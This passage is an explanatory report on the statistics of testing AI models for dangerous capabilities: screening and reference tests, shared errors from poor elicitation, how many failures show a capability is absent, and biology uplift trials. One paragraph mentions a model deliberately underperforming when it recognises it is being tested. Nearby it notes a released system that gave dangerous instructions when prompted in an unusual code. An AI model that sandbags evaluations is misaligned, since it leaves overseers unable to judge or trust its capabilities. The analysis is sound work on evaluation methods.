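The table gives a model that passes the screen but fails the reference test only a 42% probability of being dangerous, even though the reference test is the best available. Very few of the models that pass the screen are dangerous, so a reference test that wrongly flags even 2% of harmless models produces more false alarms than true ones among them. The probability depends heavily on that 2%. If the reference test wrongly flagged only one harmless model in 1,000, the probability would be 93%.

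Some reference tests could plausibly be that specific. If a model breaks into a realistic practice network while evaluators watch, and does it again the next day on a network it has not seen, the main possible sources of error are a leaked solution or a network that was too easy. Kaur similarly argues that a harmful output evaluators can reproduce shows that the model can produce it under some conditions, whereas a failure to find any may just mean that nobody found the right conditions.

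### When both tests are negative

A negative screening result alone lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 1.8%, since only 50 of the 2,850 models that pass the screen are dangerous. Adding a negative reference result lowers it to 0.4% in the table. That figure depends on the assumption that the two tests err independently, which means a dangerous model that passed the screen is no more likely than any other dangerous model to pass the reference test. That assumption is probably false for AI models.

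Suppose instead that the reference test misses every dangerous model that the screen missed. All 50 of them then pass both tests, along with 2,744 harmless models, so the probability that a model is dangerous after two negatives is 1.8%. This is slightly higher than after the screen alone, because the reference test removed only harmless models from the group. The second negative therefore gives the developer no reassurance, though the reference test might have taken months. The screen's sensitivity is still 95% and the reference test's is still 80%, so the developer could not discover the problem by checking the accuracy of each test on its own.

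The dependence between the two tests will often lie somewhere between independence and the greatest possible overlap. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* uses the midpoint to represent moderate dependence. Using the midpoint here leaves 30 dangerous models that pass both tests, and a probability of 1.1%.

Fanshawe and colleagues found this kind of overlap in data on a stool test for bowel cancer. Of 1,309 patients who took the test twice, 10 had cancer, and the first test caught 9 of them. If the errors had been independent, acting on a positive result from either test would have caught 99% of cancers. But the second test missed the same patient as the first, so the two together caught 90%. With only 10 cancers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the data can't show how strong the overlap is. The overlap might exist because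 a tumour that doesn't bleed one day may well not bleed a week later.

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the second is less sensitive among cases the first called negative and more sensitive among cases the first called positive. If the reference test missed every dangerous model that the screen missed, it would catch 800 of the 950 dangerous models that the screen flagged, instead of 760. A model with a positive screen and a negative reference result would then have an 11% chance of being dangerous, rather than 14%. Shared misses therefore slightly strengthen the case for letting a negative reference result override a positive screen, but they don't bring that chance anywhere near 1%. Their main effect is to make two negative results less reassuring than they look.

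With AI models, the most likely cause of shared misses is poor elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about the testing set-up unless it specifies how evaluators elicited the performance. If the same team prepares the model for the benchmark and for the trial, any weakness in the set-up will affect both. Suppose the invented developer forgot to switch off the model's refusals. The model would then decline to answer some of the benchmark questions and to help some of the beginners in the laboratory.

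Sometimes evaluators don't know what their tests are missing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of scientists, mentions a system that consistently gave dangerous instructions when users wrote in an unusual code. People discovered this only after the system's release, and evaluators could have run any number of tests in ordinary language without finding it. A model could also cause every test to miss the same capability by recognising when it is being tested and deliberately underperforming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a serious possibility.

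Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A different person would have to start from scratch to repeat it independently. Even then, both people might be working with the same crippled version of the model.

It is better to combine tests that fail for different reasons. The immunoblot misses recent HIV infections, which the genetic test is good at finding. The genetic test comes back negative for 2–4% of people whose infection an immunoblot confirms, most often because treatment has suppressed the virus, but those people still have the antibodies that the immunoblot detects. Galli and colleagues therefore recommend running the genetic test first and using the immunoblot only when the genetic result is negative or inconclusive. AI evaluators could similarly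 have an outside team run the reference test with prompts and tools it builds itself, or run the test on a version of the model trained not to refuse. This would remove some of the obvious reasons to expect both tests to make the same errors, though it would not guarantee that their errors are independent.

### Conditions for an override

A negative reference result should override a positive screen only if both tests bear on the same claim. If the screen raised concerns about experts, a trial with beginners can't override it. The reference test must also be sensitive enough for the model being tested. To find the required sensitivity, evaluators can divide the highest odds of the capability they can accept by the odds after the screen. This gives the largest likelihood ratio that a negative result may have. For the invented developer, with a limit of 1%, the test needs a sensitivity of at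 least 98.8%. Evaluators also need evidence that the test achieves this sensitivity with the elicitation they used.

A positive reference result needs less support to override a negative screen than a negative result needs to override a positive screen. The test must very rarely flag harmless models, and evaluators should be able to reproduce the result and rule out mundane explanations such as leaked answers. It matters little if the test misses many dangerous models, because it flagged this one. If the capability could cause severe harm, the developer may not need to establish that the model has it before acting. A 42% probability that it does would be enough reason to add safeguards while repeating the test.

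Two negative results should count as separate evidence only to the extent that the tests would fail for different reasons. If evaluators don't know how much the tests' errors overlap, the cautious assumption is that the second negative result added nothing. In the example, that means using 1.8% rather than 0.4%.

One objection is that nobody knows these accuracies for AI evaluations. To measure sensitivity, evaluators need models they already know to be dangerous. But they can only use substitute tasks, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to establish that a model has definitively reached a threshold. Kaur recommends running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, to see how often the procedure detects that capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost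 never report the detection rate, without which "a null result cannot be weighed at all".

Even a developer that reported its reference test's sensitivity would struggle to show that it was 98.8%. If the test caught all of 20 known dangerous models, it might still miss as many as one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence. It would have to catch about 240 in a row for the developer to show that it misses no more than 1.25%. The models would also have to be reasonably different, since 240 variants of one model might all be easy to catch for the same reason. Researchers can estimate accuracy without a perfect test, but their methods require their own assumptions. Data on shared errors are even scarcer. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* says that even in medicine, manufacturers typically don't report how much the results of different tests depend on one another.

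This is a good objection to publishing "14%" as if it were a measurement, but a much weaker one to the conditions themselves, because some conclusions hold across a wide range of guesses. Suppose the developer can say only that its reference test catches between 60% and 95% of dangerous models. A negative result after a positive screen would then leave a probability between 24% and 4% that the model is dangerous. The developer can't narrow that range, but it knows the probability isn't below 1%. If it can also say only that the test's specificity is between 90% and 98%, two positives would still mean a probability between 83% and 97%.

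Not knowing the tests' accuracies is therefore mainly a reason against letting a negative reference result override a positive screening result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly concludes, on different grounds, that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. The invented developer could still let its trial override the benchmark, but it would first have to argue that a trial with 50 people in each group would have detected about 79 out of every 80 dangerous models.

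## What a negative reference result can establish

One genuine break-in to a practice network shows that a model can break into that network, however often it fails afterwards. A model that fails 50 times in a row may lack the ability, or it may succeed about once in 200 attempts and need more tries than the evaluators gave it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated abilities as a lower bound on what a system can do. Failures set an upper limit on how often a model succeeds, but only at the task evaluators gave it.

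A single success gives only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model succeeds once in 300 attempts, its true rate could be as low as 1 in 5,800, at 95% confidence. A rate that low might not matter if each attempt takes an attacker weeks of laboratory work, but it matters a great deal if the attacker can automate the attempts and see immediately which ones worked.

### How many failures are enough

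Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. To conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below p, evaluators need a run of failures so long that a model with that rate would produce it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

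For a rate of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so evaluators need 299 failures in a row. For 0.1%, they need 2,995. When p is small, the number needed is roughly 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Equivalently, after n straight failures, the rate could still be about 3/n. If none of the 50 people with the model in the invented trial had finished, the true rate for people like them could still have been nearly 6%.

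Evaluators who see one success need 473 attempts to conclude that the success rate is below 1%, compared with 299 if they see none.

"95% confidence" means that 299 attempts would expose at least 95% of the models that succeed 1% of the time or more. This is the test's sensitivity to such models, not a 95% probability that the model is safe. To estimate that probability, evaluators still have to combine the sensitivity with a prior probability. The invented developer needed a sensitivity of about 98.8% before a negative result could override its benchmark. If its reference test were repeated attempts at one task, it would need about 440 failures in a row, assuming that it counted any success rate of 1% or more as dangerous and that harmless models almost never succeed.

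By the same arithmetic, an attacker who makes 299 attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success. Evaluators who fail 299 times have therefore learned most about attackers who would make no more attempts than that. If the true rate is 0.1%, the evaluators will probably see no successes, while an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. Evaluators should choose p with the attacker's likely number of attempts in mind, which for automated hacking may be far more than they can run themselves.

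### Putting the burden of proof on absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats a negative claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators choose a threshold success rate, run n independent trials and count the successes. They start by assuming that the model's true rate is at or above the threshold, and reject that assumption only if it would make so few successes unlikely.

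The one-sided test reverses the usual burden of proof. Most uplift trials start from the assumption that the model makes no difference. A trial that is too small will usually leave that assumption in place, which people may find reassuring. Under the one-sided test, an evaluation that is too small can't produce a reassuring result. Suppose evaluators see no successes in 100 attempts and announce that the model's success rate is below 1%. A model with a success rate of exactly 1% would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, so the result doesn't support their claim.

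Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive power curves. Power is the chance that a test will support a conclusion when the conclusion is true, which here means the chance that evaluators can show a model to be below the threshold when it really is. For a threshold of 1% and a test that requires 299 straight failures, it depends on how far below the threshold the model is:

| True success rate | Chance of 299 failures in a row |
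|---|---|
| 1% (at the threshold) | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.01% | 97% |

With the minimum of 299 attempts, evaluators would fail to clear a model at half the threshold nearly four times out of five. To have an 80% chance of clearing it, they would need roughly 2,000 attempts and a rule that allowed about a dozen successes. The minimum therefore makes sense only if the evaluators expect the model to be almost incapable of the task.

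Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. A developer could dispute the implied thresholds. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology, for example, includes no success rate, so anyone testing it this way has to supply one. But a developer that rejects the critic's number should offer its own, because without a number nobody can work out how many failures would be enough.

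Other critics object to negative findings on less mathematical grounds. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed a 2026 risk report by Anthropic in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, that a survey about use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size.

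Testing for several capabilities makes it harder to justify clearing a model on all of them. If a developer clears a model on five capabilities at 95% confidence each, and the model is exactly at the threshold on all five, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is about 23%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, would require 99% confidence for each capability, which for a 1% threshold means 459 straight failures instead of 299. In Amazon's planning study, where the researchers had to prove uplift, the same correction made it easier for the model to pass.

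### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

Evaluators often want to check results as they arrive and stop early. They need a rule designed for this, because if they stop whenever the results look reassuring, each extra check gives them another chance to be misled. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a standard method, the sequential probability ratio test. They calculate that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed number of trials, with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

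To use it, evaluators choose two success rates, one that would count as the capability being present and a lower one that would count as its being absent. In this illustration, the rates are 5% and 0.5%. The evaluators accept a 5% chance of clearing a model at the higher rate and a 5% chance of flagging one at the lower rate. After each trial they update the likelihood ratio of the results so far, with the higher rate on top. A success is ten times as probable at the higher rate (0.05/0.005), so it multiplies the ratio by 10. A failure is slightly less probable at the higher rate (0.95/0.995), so it multiplies the ratio by about 0.955. After s successes and f failures, the ratio is

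10^s × 0.955^f

The evaluators conclude that the capability is absent if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and that it is present if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. They continue testing while the ratio is between those limits.

If the model never succeeds, the ratio falls below the lower limit after 64 failures. One success isn't enough to declare the capability present, but it offsets about 50 failures, so the evaluators would need 115 trials in total to declare the capability absent. If a second success comes by the 37th trial, they stop and declare it present.

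A fixed design with the same two rates needs 124 trials and clears the model if the model succeeds at most twice. When the model's true rate is 0.5%, the sequential test takes about 80 trials on average, roughly a third fewer. A particular run can still take longer than the fixed design, because two widely spaced successes would keep the evaluators testing until at least the 166th trial.

The choice of rates matters more than the saving. In this example, a model that succeeds 2% of the time falls between the rates for "present" and "absent", and the test would clear it about half the time. A developer worried by a 2% rate should set the higher rate at 2%, which would raise the requirement from 64 straight failures to 194. The developer could also reduce the chance of the more dangerous mistake, clearing a model at the 5% rate, from 5% to 1%. That would raise the requirement from 64 straight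 failures to 99.

### Three hundred runs of one task

All these numbers apply only to independent attempts at a single kind of task. If a model fails 300 times to break into one practice network, evaluators can be fairly sure that it rarely breaks into that network, but they have tested it on only one. If they drew that network at random from a large collection, and the model either can or can't break into each one, it could still be able to break into nearly all the others.

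Spreading the runs over ten networks helps, but less than it appears to. Suppose evaluators choose ten networks at random, try each 30 times and see no successes. Those 300 failures count as only ten observations for estimating how many networks the model could break into. At 95% confidence, the model might still be able to break into as many as 26% of the networks in the collection. Getting that figure below 1% would take failures on 299 different networks, with enough runs on each to detect whether the model could break in.

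Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, prove a more general version of this. They define a capability over a whole family of tasks and ask how many runs evaluators need to estimate the model's performance on every task in it. In their worst case, the model's success rate on each task is independently slightly above or slightly below one half, so results on one task don't help predict results on another. However evaluators divide their runs, at least one task gets no more than the average number of runs, so the total they need grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

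Evaluators need fewer runs if the tasks overlap. Wu and colleagues show that when one pool of questions can represent all the tasks reasonably well, evaluators can reuse each result, and the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of tasks. But they also prove that black-box tests can't guarantee in general that a model is correct in every case, because it could make all its mistakes on a few cases that nobody tried. A dangerous model could likewise succeed only on a few untried cases, as did the system that gave dangerous instructions only when users wrote in an unusual code.

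Unlike the models in these worst cases, a real model that is bad at one hacking task is usually bad at similar ones. A varied set of failures is therefore some evidence about tasks outside the set. The formula for straight failures can't measure how strong that evidence is, because that depends on how real models behave. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* accepts that test results can support statistical predictions about tasks from the same set, but points out that real-world tasks don't come from a standardised test set.

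### The laboratory trial

A success shows less in a trial with people, because a beginner who completes a laboratory project with a model might have completed it with only the internet. To measure uplift, a trial needs enough successes across its two groups, whether or not the model turns out to provide any uplift.

The 153-person laboratory trial, the largest public one of its kind, did not get enough. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Participants had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with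 the companies' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to attempt five harmless tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed the work did not know who had used a model. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

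| Measure | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| A "typical" task, from later pooled analysis | n/a | n/a | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The group with models did slightly worse on the main measure, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The interval runs from a reduction of about three quarters to an increase of more than two and a half times, so on this measure alone, the models could have seriously hindered the group or helped it considerably.

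The trial was well run in other respects. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as failures. Leaving them out gives almost the same ratio, 0.80. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions either. The researchers lowered the success criterion for one task after the trial ended, which would normally be worrying, but they did it before they knew who was in which group.

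The trial's main weakness was that the tasks turned out to be too hard. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks, and at those rates about 75 people in each group would have been enough. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By the usual formula, a 90% chance of detecting a doubling would have required well over 400 people in each group.

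By Bayes' rule, such a result should do little to change anyone's mind. In the invented developer's case, a positive screen left a 44% probability that the model was dangerous. If "dangerous" means that the model doubles a beginner's odds, a trial with 36% power and a 5% false-alarm rate would miss a dangerous model 64% of the time and clear a harmless one 95% of the time. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, and lowers the probability only to 35%. If "dangerous" means tripling the odds, the probability falls to 18%. This calculation treats all non-significant results alike, so it slightly understates the evidence against danger when the group with models did worse than the group without. The developer still couldn't use a trial of this strength to dismiss its benchmark result.

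### Progress without completion

Because so few people finished, the researchers built a statistical model after the trial that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. The ratio of 1.42 in the table is its prediction for a typical task of this kind. Its estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers put the probability that the AI models help at all on a typical task at 85.5%.

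This estimate is more useful than the main result because it uses the many successes on easier tasks, but it depends more on assumptions. The pooling assumes that the five tasks are related, so a benefit on one raises the estimate for the others. But the models clearly did better on some tasks than on others. They gave participants usable instructions for cell culture, but often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing DNA sequences, where slightly fewer people succeeded with models than without them. A developer worried about a project that depends on DNA sequence analysis should be wary of an average across all five tasks.

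Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. More people completed each step with models than without, except for the last step of the DNA task. They estimate the probability that the models helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The results for the 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has nearly always completed the first four. If the models only helped people get started, that early advantage could show up at many later steps.

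The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a significant difference. The researchers say in their discussion that access to models improved cell culture performance, which is somewhat stronger than their planned analysis supports. That analysis included everyone, and its result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). The researchers also did not correct for testing several tasks.

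Partial progress could still matter for safety. Someone who gets three quarters of the way through a dangerous project in eight weeks has done no harm, but they might finish given another eight. The trial can't show whether the extra progress would have led to more completions, or whether both groups would have got stuck at the same difficult steps.

### Novices at a computer

Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some with up to 13 hours allowed. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the researchers estimate that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with models did better than those without on seven of the eight sets.

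The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy was about 3.4 times as high (17% versus 5%). The interval they report for the 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio, and the odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies here because both accuracies are low, but the gap would be larger on easier tasks.

The study has its own problem with independence. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and not using them. Comparing each person's results with and without models removes differences in ability, but the sample is still small. Another 47 people, who could program, did the coding tasks, typically one each. The study provides strong evidence that models help with these questions, but weaker evidence that they would help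 novices in general by the same amount.

On the one set where models didn't help, both groups had received the key scientific paper on the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models didn't help because participants only had to read the paper, not search for the right literature, though some models also refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right about the paper, part of the benefit on the other sets came from help with finding information, which may be less of an obstacle in a laboratory than learning to use the equipment.

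Models alone often outscored the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, models scored 49% on their own and novices with models scored 25%, so the novices had access to better answers than they submitted.

If models triple accuracy on digital problems but improve success on laboratory tasks only 1.4-fold, most of the advantage is lost between the written answer and the finished laboratory work. The interval for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62, below the threefold digital gain, so the data are evidence against the digital effect carrying over in full, but they don't show that it vanishes.

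### What the trial settled

The laboratory trial did settle one disagreement, at least for the models it used. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the result, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, the forecasts were that 12% of people with only the internet would finish the core tasks, compared with 27% of people with models, a gain of 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so a gain of 15 points is very unlikely.

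The trial also provided a baseline, the success rate of people without models. Forecasters had expected this rate to be about twice as high as it was. Without the baseline, a success rate of 5% among people with models would have been hard to interpret. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), says that the baseline had been a major point of disagreement, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the results.

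Whether a possible gain of up to 6.9 points is reassuring depends on how the developer defined its threshold. If crossing it means that a large share of novices who would otherwise fail now succeed, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not cross it under these conditions. If crossing it means doubling the number of people who could succeed, the trial leaves the question open, because doubling the 6.6% baseline would add only 6.6 points. For harms that a single person could cause, the second definition seems closer to what people are worried about, because a small share of a large population can still be a lot of people.

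There is also disagreement about whether the participants used the models well enough. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a picture to one, although pictures could have helped with troubleshooting. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The researchers also barred participants from practising or studying outside the sessions, though a real attacker could do both. With better users, the same models might have helped more, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

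Unskilled attackers might use models badly too, so the trial is reasonable evidence about what typical novices would do in eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about what a determined novice could do, which a developer usually needs to know to rule out severe harm. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which is some evidence that heavier use would not have helped. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

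The trial also left out important parts of a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so the result of one never had to work in the next. These omissions make it hard to say how dangerous even a successful participant would have been. They could also make the trial understate or overstate uplift, since models might be especially useful for planning and for joining steps together, or might be no help with the parts that remain hard. The trial provides no direct evidence about experts.

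The age of the models also limits what the result can establish. Two new models came out during the trial, and participants could use them only for its last few weeks or days. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, all three companies had released newer models, so a developer would need a separate argument to apply the result to those.

No public laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have followed. The study closest in size is RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned. Its 157 participants took part between September 2025 and January 2026, but they worked on cybersecurity challenges, so their results can't be used to update the estimate for laboratory work.

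The METR article suggests running a new trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, but according to the article, finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. Most of the costs are fixed, so letting participants use one more model adds little to the total. Repeating the trial at the same size with newer models would show whether the effect had become large. To find out whether models double a beginner's chances, the organisers would also need several hundred more participants, easier tasks or a trial longer than eight weeks.

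## When the reference test is itself imperfect

Evaluators usually don't know which models have the capability, so they judge a screening test by how well it agrees with a reference test. When the two tests disagree, evaluators count it as an error in the screening test, even if the reference test was wrong.

### Mistakes that count against the screen

Suppose (again with invented figures) that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability and that a screen flags exactly those 100. The evaluators don't know that the screen is perfect, so they check it against a reference test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

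| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive (all dangerous) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Screen negative (all harmless) | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

The screen flagged 80 of the 98 models that the reference test flagged, for an apparent sensitivity of 81.6%. It cleared 882 of the 902 that the reference test cleared, for an apparent specificity of 97.8%. The 18 models it seems to have missed are harmless ones that the reference test wrongly flagged, but the evaluators would conclude that the screen misses nearly one dangerous model in five.

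Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derive the general formula. If the two tests err independently,

apparent sensitivity = [π × Se × Se_ref + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)(1 − Sp_ref)] / [π × Se_ref + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_ref)]

Here π is the share of models with the capability, Se and Sp are the screen's true sensitivity and specificity, and Se_ref and Sp_ref are the reference test's. The numerator is the share of models that both tests flag, rightly or wrongly. The denominator is the share that the reference test flags.

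The reference test's false alarms lower the screen's apparent sensitivity, and its misses lower the screen's apparent specificity. The first effect gets worse as the capability gets rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the reference test would flag 16 of them along with about 20 harmless ones, and the perfect screen would seem to catch only 45% of dangerous models.

If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, the bias can instead make the screen look better than it is. A screen that made the same errors as the reference test would flag the same 98 models and appear flawless, even though it missed 20 dangerous ones. This may be the more likely problem with AI models, because poor elicitation can weaken both tests at once.

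### Correcting for known error rates

Evaluators who know the reference test's error rates can work backwards from its results. In the example, it flags 98 of the 1,000 models, or 9.8%. That figure combines the dangerous models it catches with the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

apparent share = π × Se_ref + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_ref)

Solving for the true share gives

π = (apparent share + Sp_ref − 1) / (Se_ref + Sp_ref − 1)

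With these numbers, π is (0.098 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1), which is 0.078/0.78, or exactly 10%.

A similar formula corrects the screen's sensitivity. For the numerator, evaluators multiply the number of models the screen flagged by the reference test's specificity, then subtract the number of those flagged models that the reference test cleared. For the denominator, they take the number of models the reference test flagged and subtract the total number of models times the reference test's false-alarm rate. Here that gives (100 × 0.98 − 20)/(98 − 1,000 × 0.02) = 78/78, so the corrected sensitivity is 100%.

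*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) applies this correction to a study of a test for precancerous cells in 261 patients. Judged against biopsy, the test appeared to catch 65% of cases. But an earlier study had put the biopsy's sensitivity at 74% and its specificity at 91%. The correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity to 89%, which could change a doctor's mind about using it.

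The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If the evaluators in the example thought the reference test's specificity was 95% instead of 98%, they would calculate that the screen catches 156% of dangerous models, which is obviously wrong. But if they thought it was 99%, they would get a believable 90% and wrongly conclude that a perfect screen misses 10% of dangerous models.

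In simulations, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that the method works well when the tests err independently, but can give impossible answers when fewer than 10% or more than 90% of cases have the condition. With 1% prevalence, one set of simulations produced an average sensitivity of more than five trillion because the formula divided by numbers close to zero. The method also fails when the tests make the same mistakes. It gives a sensitivity of 123% for the screen that copies all the reference test's errors.

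Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have measured error rates, so here too they would have to try a range of plausible ones.

### Combining imperfect tests

Evaluators can also combine two or more imperfect reference tests into a composite reference standard, using the "both positive" or "either positive" rule. The composite must not include the screen, because evaluators use the composite to judge the screen.

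Subtil and colleagues compare these rules on an example in which 10% of cases have the condition. The test under study has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The two reference tests are poor at finding cases (60% sensitivity) but rarely give false alarms (95% specificity). All three tests err independently. Their formulas give the following results:

| What evaluators treat as the truth | Apparent sensitivity (true value 90%) | Apparent specificity (true value 90%) |
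|---|---|---|
| One reference test | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Both reference tests positive | 85.3% | 84.7% |
| Either reference test positive | 49.1% | 88.5% |
| Second reference test used only for disagreements | 93.8% | 89.5% |

Requiring a positive result on both reference tests improves the sensitivity estimate by removing nearly all the false alarms, but it worsens the specificity estimate because many real cases now count as negative. Accepting a positive on either test does the reverse. Evaluators therefore need to decide which estimate matters more before they choose a rule. The tests they combine also need to fail for different reasons.

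The last row of the table shows discrepant analysis, in which evaluators accept the result when the screen and the first reference test agree, and use a second reference test only when the two disagree. This method comes closest to the true values here, but statisticians have long criticised it, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity.

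The objection to rechecking only the disagreements is that it can never make the screen look less accurate overall. Each recheck either leaves the disagreement in place or counts the screen as correct, and cases where both tests are wrong are never rechecked. In this example, the screen and the first reference test agree on 83.2% of cases. If evaluators settled each disagreement by tossing a coin, half of the tosses would favour the screen, so it would appear to be right 91.6% of the time, more than its true 90%.

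Rechecking a random sample of the agreements would expose some of the shared mistakes. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) describe versions of the method that do this, but say it is unclear whether these versions remove enough of the bias.

Latent class models do without a reference test altogether. They treat the true status of every case as unknown and estimate the accuracy of all the tests together from how often the tests agree. If tests A and B err independently, they agree more often than chance only because both respond to the capability. The excess is

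c_AB = P(A and B positive) − P(A positive) × P(B positive) = π(1 − π) × J_A × J_B

where J is a test's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. A perfect test has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. With a third test, C, evaluators can isolate A:

c_AB × c_AC / c_BC = π(1 − π) × J_A²

Evaluators can do the same for B and C, and use the share of cases in which all three tests are positive to find π. Three tests provide seven independent frequencies, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (three sensitivities, three specificities and π). A second solution swaps the dangerous and harmless groups, but evaluators exclude it by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

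Three tests provide just enough data for the estimates, leaving none to check whether the tests' errors are independent. More tests would help, but statistical models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the same data equally well and still give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. The estimates also don't show what distinguishes the two groups. If all three tests depend on the AI model's willingness to answer, the analysis might separate AI models that refuse from those that don't, and evaluators might mistake this for a difference in capability.

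An expert panel can also decide the status of each case after looking at all the evidence, including evidence that no formula could handle, such as a transcript in which a model nearly succeeds. This method assumes that the experts can recognise the capability and don't all share the same misconception. If they see the screening result first, their verdict will partly reflect it, so evaluators can't use that verdict to measure the screen's accuracy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the screening results along with everything else, which is sensible for deciding about a release but would make its decisions a poor standard for judging the screen.

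### Checking only the positives

Running the reference test only on models that the screen flags hides the screen's misses. If the screen has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on the same 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, it flags 90 dangerous models and 90 harmless ones. Evaluators then run a reference test on those 180, and this time the reference test makes no mistakes.

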